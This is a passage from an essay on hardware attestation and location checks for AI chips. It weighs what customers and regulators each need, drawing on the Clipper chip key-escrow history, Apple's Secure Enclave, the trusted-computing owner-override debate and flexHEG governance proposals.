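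The two aims also need different success rates. Schumacher suggests that an export agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance, which for the Malaysian data center would mean losing 20 of its 400 chips. The developer's model runs on fifty eight-chip servers, and a thief needs only one of them. If each server independently had a 95% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all fifty resisted would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

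Schumacher's criticism is right about the label but weaker on the engineering. A signature check works the same way whichever policy it serves, so two programs can use the same check even if they define trust differently. He also writes that proposals for improving export compliance don't include trusted microcontrollers, although his own paper mentions proposals for governable AI chips that build on these microcontrollers.

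### Protection built for cooperative owners

A regulator can misread a commercial guarantee by overlooking which attacks it covers. If the Commerce Department took a passed attestation check as proof that an owner hadn't tampered with a chip, it would be relying on products whose vendors exclude from their security guarantees the physical attacks an owner could carry out.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain why commercial security tends to fall short of what governments need. Chipmakers cut security testing to release products before competitors, and buyers are often poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. The security functions may also be tied so closely to one company's processors that a government couldn't ask other manufacturers to copy them.

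Advocates can reply that a regulator doesn't need a feature that always works. Even Aarne and Petrie, who want hardware that could withstand attacks by a state, expect an international body to start with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. This reply is good if officials treat a pass as one piece of evidence and keep inspecting. It is weaker if a pass earns a reward, such as the larger licence-free allowance that Burga proposed for certified chips, because smugglers then have more to gain from faking a pass.

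### The Clipper chip and the Secure Enclave

A customer can be misled in the opposite direction, by buying protection that someone else can unlock. The Clipper chip is the standard example, though the government was more candid about it than the chip's reputation suggests.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip in April 1993 as part of a voluntary program to improve the security and privacy of telephone calls while preserving lawful wiretaps. The chip would encrypt calls, and officials with legal authorization could decrypt them. The arrangement, known as key escrow, worked as follows:

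1. The maker gave each chip its own secret key, split into two parts, and deposited the parts in two separate databases.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a copy of the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key, along with its serial number.
3. Officials running a wiretap recorded the call and recovered the serial number.
4. They showed their authorization to the two bodies that kept the databases, and each body supplied its part of the chip's key.
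5. With both parts, the officials could recover the key for the call and listen to it.

The White House denied that the interests of customers and police had to conflict, claiming the chip "harmoniously balanced" the two concerns. Splitting the key did make abuse by a single official harder. But the customer's protection against attackers still had an exception for officials, and the customer could neither see when they used it nor refuse. The encryption method was also secret. The government offered to let outside experts examine it, but everyone else had to trust their report.

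The government also intervened in the market. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that AT&T, his employer at the time, announced a telephone encryption device in 1992 that gave the government no access. Officials persuaded AT&T to put Clipper in it and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the originals, so customers could no longer buy telephone encryption from it without government access. No other company ever produced a full product with escrow.

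In 1994 Blaze found a weakness that let someone use the Clipper chip's encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the weakness affected only the law enforcement feature and left users' privacy intact. NIST was right, which shows that the chip's guarantee to the government could fail while its guarantee to customers held. The reverse was also possible, since a thief who copied the escrow databases would have exposed customers' calls without affecting official wiretaps.

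NIST added that people avoiding wiretaps would more likely choose a device without escrow. That was a plausible answer to Blaze, but it also suggested that criminals could avoid the program, since NIST (1994) had described using escrowed devices as "totally voluntary" in the standard. A smuggler today has fewer alternatives to an Nvidia chip than a criminal in 1994 had to a Clipper phone, so a check on every Nvidia chip would be harder to avoid.

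Blaze doubts that better engineering would have saved Clipper. The key databases would have attracted thieves, and the chip added expensive hardware to do what software could increasingly do for almost nothing. The government's main leverage was its export controls on strong encryption, which it relaxed by the end of the decade. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) formally remained in place until the agency withdrew it in October 2015.

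The Secure Enclave is the security module in Apple's phones. According to MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014), each enclave receives a unique key during manufacture that other parts of the phone can't read and Apple doesn't know. There is no second copy of this key for an official to request or a thief to steal from a database. The enclave also measures its start-up process and ties some keys to that measurement. Customers still depend on Apple for software, because the enclave runs only software that Apple has signed.

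A location report is closer to the Secure Enclave than to Clipper, as long as it doesn't give the department a key to anything the customer stores. An operating licence is closer to Clipper because its issuer can withhold something the customer needs, even though the issuer can't read the weights. The customer also can't check a promise to withhold it only on legal grounds.

### Whether attestation serves the owner

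In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and other companies planned to add security hardware to ordinary PCs, an effort known as trusted computing. The hardware would protect keys and memory from malicious software and let a PC attest to which programs it was running. In *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), the EFF welcomed most of the plan but objected to attestation because the design didn't distinguish between protecting owners and protecting a computer against its owner.

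Schoen's examples were mostly commercial. Microsoft's MSN service had briefly refused to serve people who used competing browsers, and they got around the block by making their browsers imitate Microsoft's. With attestation, the site could have demanded signed proof of which browser each visitor was using. The same method could enforce copying restrictions, block rival software or force customers to upgrade.

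Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting an owner who was physically at the machine make the security chip sign a report of any software the owner chose, whether or not it was running. A virus couldn't use this "owner override," so an unexpected change would still show up. A passed check would mean "nobody has changed this software without the owner's knowledge" instead of "nobody has changed this software." Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* concluded that the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen reported that the companies resisted the idea.

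An override would destroy a regulator-facing guarantee. The Malaysian company could install firmware without a location check, use the override to report the approved version, and send the department a perfectly valid signature. If honest owners always pass, the department's remaining suspicion after a pass is

chance of cheating after a pass = c × q ÷ (c × q + 1 − c)

where c is the chance of cheating that the department assumed beforehand and q is the chance that a cheat passes. Suppose c is 10%. If attestation catches 95% of cheats, q is 5%, and a pass lowers the suspicion to about 0.6%. With an override, every cheat passes, so q is 100% and the suspicion stays at 10%. The report has told the department nothing.

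Schoen accepted this drawback, conceding that nobody could then trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner. He gave cheating in online games as an example. But tenants would face the same drawback. If the cloud company could choose what its chips reported, the Canadian developer's key service might release the key to a machine running spyware. The EFF's critique suited a PC that one person both owned and used, but the tenant of a rented AI server is paying for the very property that the EFF objected to.

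Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, made the related criticism that the override would disable every service with a legitimate reason to guard against dishonest users. He suggested keeping the reports truthful and limiting by law what recipients could do with them. For example, a messaging company could reject a rival's program for being insecure, but not for competing with its own. Bechtold admitted that companies could disguise other motives as security concerns, and that some countries, particularly the United States, were unlikely to pass such a law soon.

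Supporters of trusted computing argued more simply that an owner could always decline to give a report. Schoen thought this underestimated the pressure that a powerful company could apply. The Trusted Computing Group's draft principles discouraged coercion but allowed it where an industry considered it necessary to stay in business, and he replied that most companies describe all their controversial decisions that way. He also objected to calling a feature "under the owner's control" when the owner could only turn it on or off. Schoen had already warned in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003) that such features could reduce owners' control even if they were opt-in.

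### Reused readings and divided duties

Data collected for maintenance can be used for other purposes without any change to the software that collects it. Reusing existing readings may be cheaper than collecting new ones, and a government with legal authority may often be able to demand a company's records anyway. But readings that are good enough to guide repairs may be a poor basis for suspecting a company of wrongdoing.

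At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 4.5 of every 1,000 chips stop reporting each year. If smugglers divert one more, a maintenance team would still want an alert for every chip that stops reporting. An enforcement team that assumed each of those chips had been diverted would be wrong about 82% of the time. It could use the readings to decide where to investigate, but not to cut off a customer. Operators who knew about the enforcement use would also have a reason to report less, which would make the tool worse at maintenance.

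A limit like Bechtold's would help. The chipmaker could commit in the contract to use temperature and error readings only for repairs, and collect location evidence separately under different terms. The limit would bind the chipmaker but wouldn't stop a court or a new law from requiring it to hand over the readings, so the safest course is to delete them once the repair is done.

Nvidia's own position is harder to resolve because it sells the chips, signs their firmware and has promised to help auditors check them. Suppose a researcher tells Nvidia about a flaw that lets an owner fake a location reply. Customers will want prompt details in case the flaw also endangers their data. The Commerce Department may prefer that Nvidia say nothing publicly until every chip has a patch, because smugglers would learn what to try from a warning. A suspicious location reading creates a similar conflict.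 Asking the owner first gives a smuggler time to prepare an excuse, while going to the department first may expose an honest owner to a needless investigation.

AT&T was in a similar position in 1994, when one of its own researchers, Matt Blaze, found the weakness in a system that AT&T sold to customers and had adopted at the government's request. Blaze recalls that some executives couldn't understand why he would publish. His managers at Bell Labs supported him, and the NSA staff he had sent a draft to were good-natured about it. That outcome depended on the decency of a few people and on the flaw not exposing customers' calls.

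Chipmakers can fairly reply that they already owe duties to both customers and export authorities. They could reduce the conflict by publishing rules before a case arises. A sensible rule would be to tell customers immediately about any flaw that exposes their data, even if the flaw also weakens a location check. CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the servers would take decisions about suspicious readings away from Nvidia. It wouldn't help with flaws, because Nvidia would still write the firmware.

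### Separate reports and limited answers

A chip could use one key to sign reports for tenants and another to sign location replies for a regulator. The regulator's servers would accept only replies signed with the second key, and a company that obtained both the reports and the replies couldn't use the signing key to match a tenant's work to a particular chip. This reduces what the regulator learns by accident. However, a chipmaker that installed both keys and kept a record of them could still make the match, and an attacker who breaks into the chip may get both keys.

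The contents of the reports matter as much as the keys. The Trusted Computing Group describes cloud operators checking many signals, such as whether a machine came through the expected supply chain, and showing customers only a few of them. A regulator's report could be limited further, to a chip identity, a country and a date. But the group wants customers to see hardware serial numbers. If the regulator's report used the same numbers, anyone holding both reports could match them despite the separate keys.

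Schoen wanted to go further and let only registered parties verify a report, with independent bodies rather than manufacturers issuing the certificates, but he hadn't worked out a mechanism. He also suggested signatures that take a lot of computing to check, so that a business partner could verify a few but no company could demand them from the general public. A government could still check them in bulk. If each check took a minute, one processor would need almost two years to check a million chips, but 700 processors could finish in a day.

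When customers run their own verifier, the chipmaker doesn't see the results of their checks, and a compromised verification service is less likely to pass a bad machine unnoticed. Customers still need the expected firmware values from the chipmaker. The Trusted Computing Group sees some protection in the separation between chip vendors and cloud operators, since both would have to collude to deceive a customer, but it notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. The regulator can't use a verifier that the owner runs, so this design requires two verifiers.

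Country-level answers can also limit what the regulator sees. CNAS proposes location checks that reveal neither a chip's precise position nor what it is doing. The server would report only that the chip is outside the forbidden countries or that the check was inconclusive, which is enough for export enforcement. The server's operator would still see the delays and internet addresses behind each answer, which can locate the chip far more precisely, so the operator needs to delete them quickly. Frequent answers would also reveal when a data center switches its machines on and off, though checking weekly instead of hourly would hide most of that.

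Logs could deter misuse of the remaining data. Each time an official or an engineer looked up a chip, the server would add an entry that incorporates a hash of the previous one, so nobody could delete an entry without breaking the chain. The owner could then see who had looked and when. Clipper gave its users no such log. An investigator wouldn't want a smuggler to see the entry immediately, so the log might have to delay showing it by, say, 90 days. The log couldn't record what someone did with the data after copying it, and it would have no effect if owners never read it.

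### Open firmware and shared control

The most ambitious attempt to satisfy both customers and regulators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the sealed enclosure with a second processor that IFP's essay promotes. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose making the whole design open source. Owners could compile updates from the published code and review anything the device sent out. The device would never "phone home" without their permission and could work with no outside connection.

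This design mostly replaces reporting with control. The chip applies the agreed rules itself, so the regulator needs much less information from the owner. Under the five-part definition, the customer is better off on who sees the result and worse off on who holds the keys. A cloud company might welcome the trade if it fears surveillance, but would probably rather send a weekly report if it fears a shutdown.

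Open code lets outsiders look for back doors but doesn't guarantee that they will find them. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA slipped subtle weaknesses into two public encryption standards. They consider enclosures harder to check than code because physical security is a less developed science. As a partial remedy, they suggest that designers justify every choice to partners who don't trust them.

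They also suggest a device with two security processors, each from a rival bloc of countries, that locks if the two disagree. As an illustration, they suppose that this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which adds $1,500 for a $30,000 chip. A Malaysian company could trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as the blocs didn't collude. But if any disagreement locks the device, a hidden flaw in one processor could be enough to stop the chip. The arrangement therefore protects customers' secrets better than their ability to keep working.

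Shared control of updates is the other main safeguard. Petrie and colleagues propose that the device accept new rules only if k of n authorized parties sign them. With five parties and four required signatures, no single government could change the rules, and any two parties could block a change. Customers benefit only if the signers represent their interests, because five governments that agreed with one another could impose any rules they liked on a cloud company that was not a signer.

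Blocking updates is also risky. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Under that rule, a deadlock between the parties would disable lawful owners' chips. The proposed solution is to permanently approve one version of the firmware that has only a minimal rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, and to let any owner return to it. This prevents the parties from steadily tightening the rules, but it conflicts with the rollback protection that keeps attackers from reinstalling old firmware. If someone found a flaw in the permanent version, an owner could return to it and exploit the flaw, and the parties couldn't withdraw the version without breaking their promise.

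As of August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the design was feasible but not that it could be secure enough at an acceptable cost. They were helping to build a prototype for under $5,000 per unit, but they didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements.

### Plain labels

Labelling is the cheapest of these measures and could start with products already on sale. A label for a location check might read: "This chip reports its country to the US Commerce Department once a week. The owner cannot turn this off. It will not help recover a chip stolen before installation." A buyer would then know who receives the result and which protection is missing. A label for an operating licence should name the issuer and state how long the chip runs if the issuer stops responding.

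Schoen thought disclosure was necessary but expected it to achieve little by itself. Vendors already disclosed restrictions in licence agreements that few customers read. He also noted that a program that offers security functions to other programs may have no way to determine what rules they will enforce with them. Chipmakers face the same problem over time, since an accurate label can become wrong within months. A label would therefore be more useful if the chipmaker also committed to tell customers about any new recipient or purpose in advance and to let them leave without losing repairs or future supplies. A chipmaker under government pressure may be unable to promise customers that they can leave on those terms, in which case it should state that on the label.
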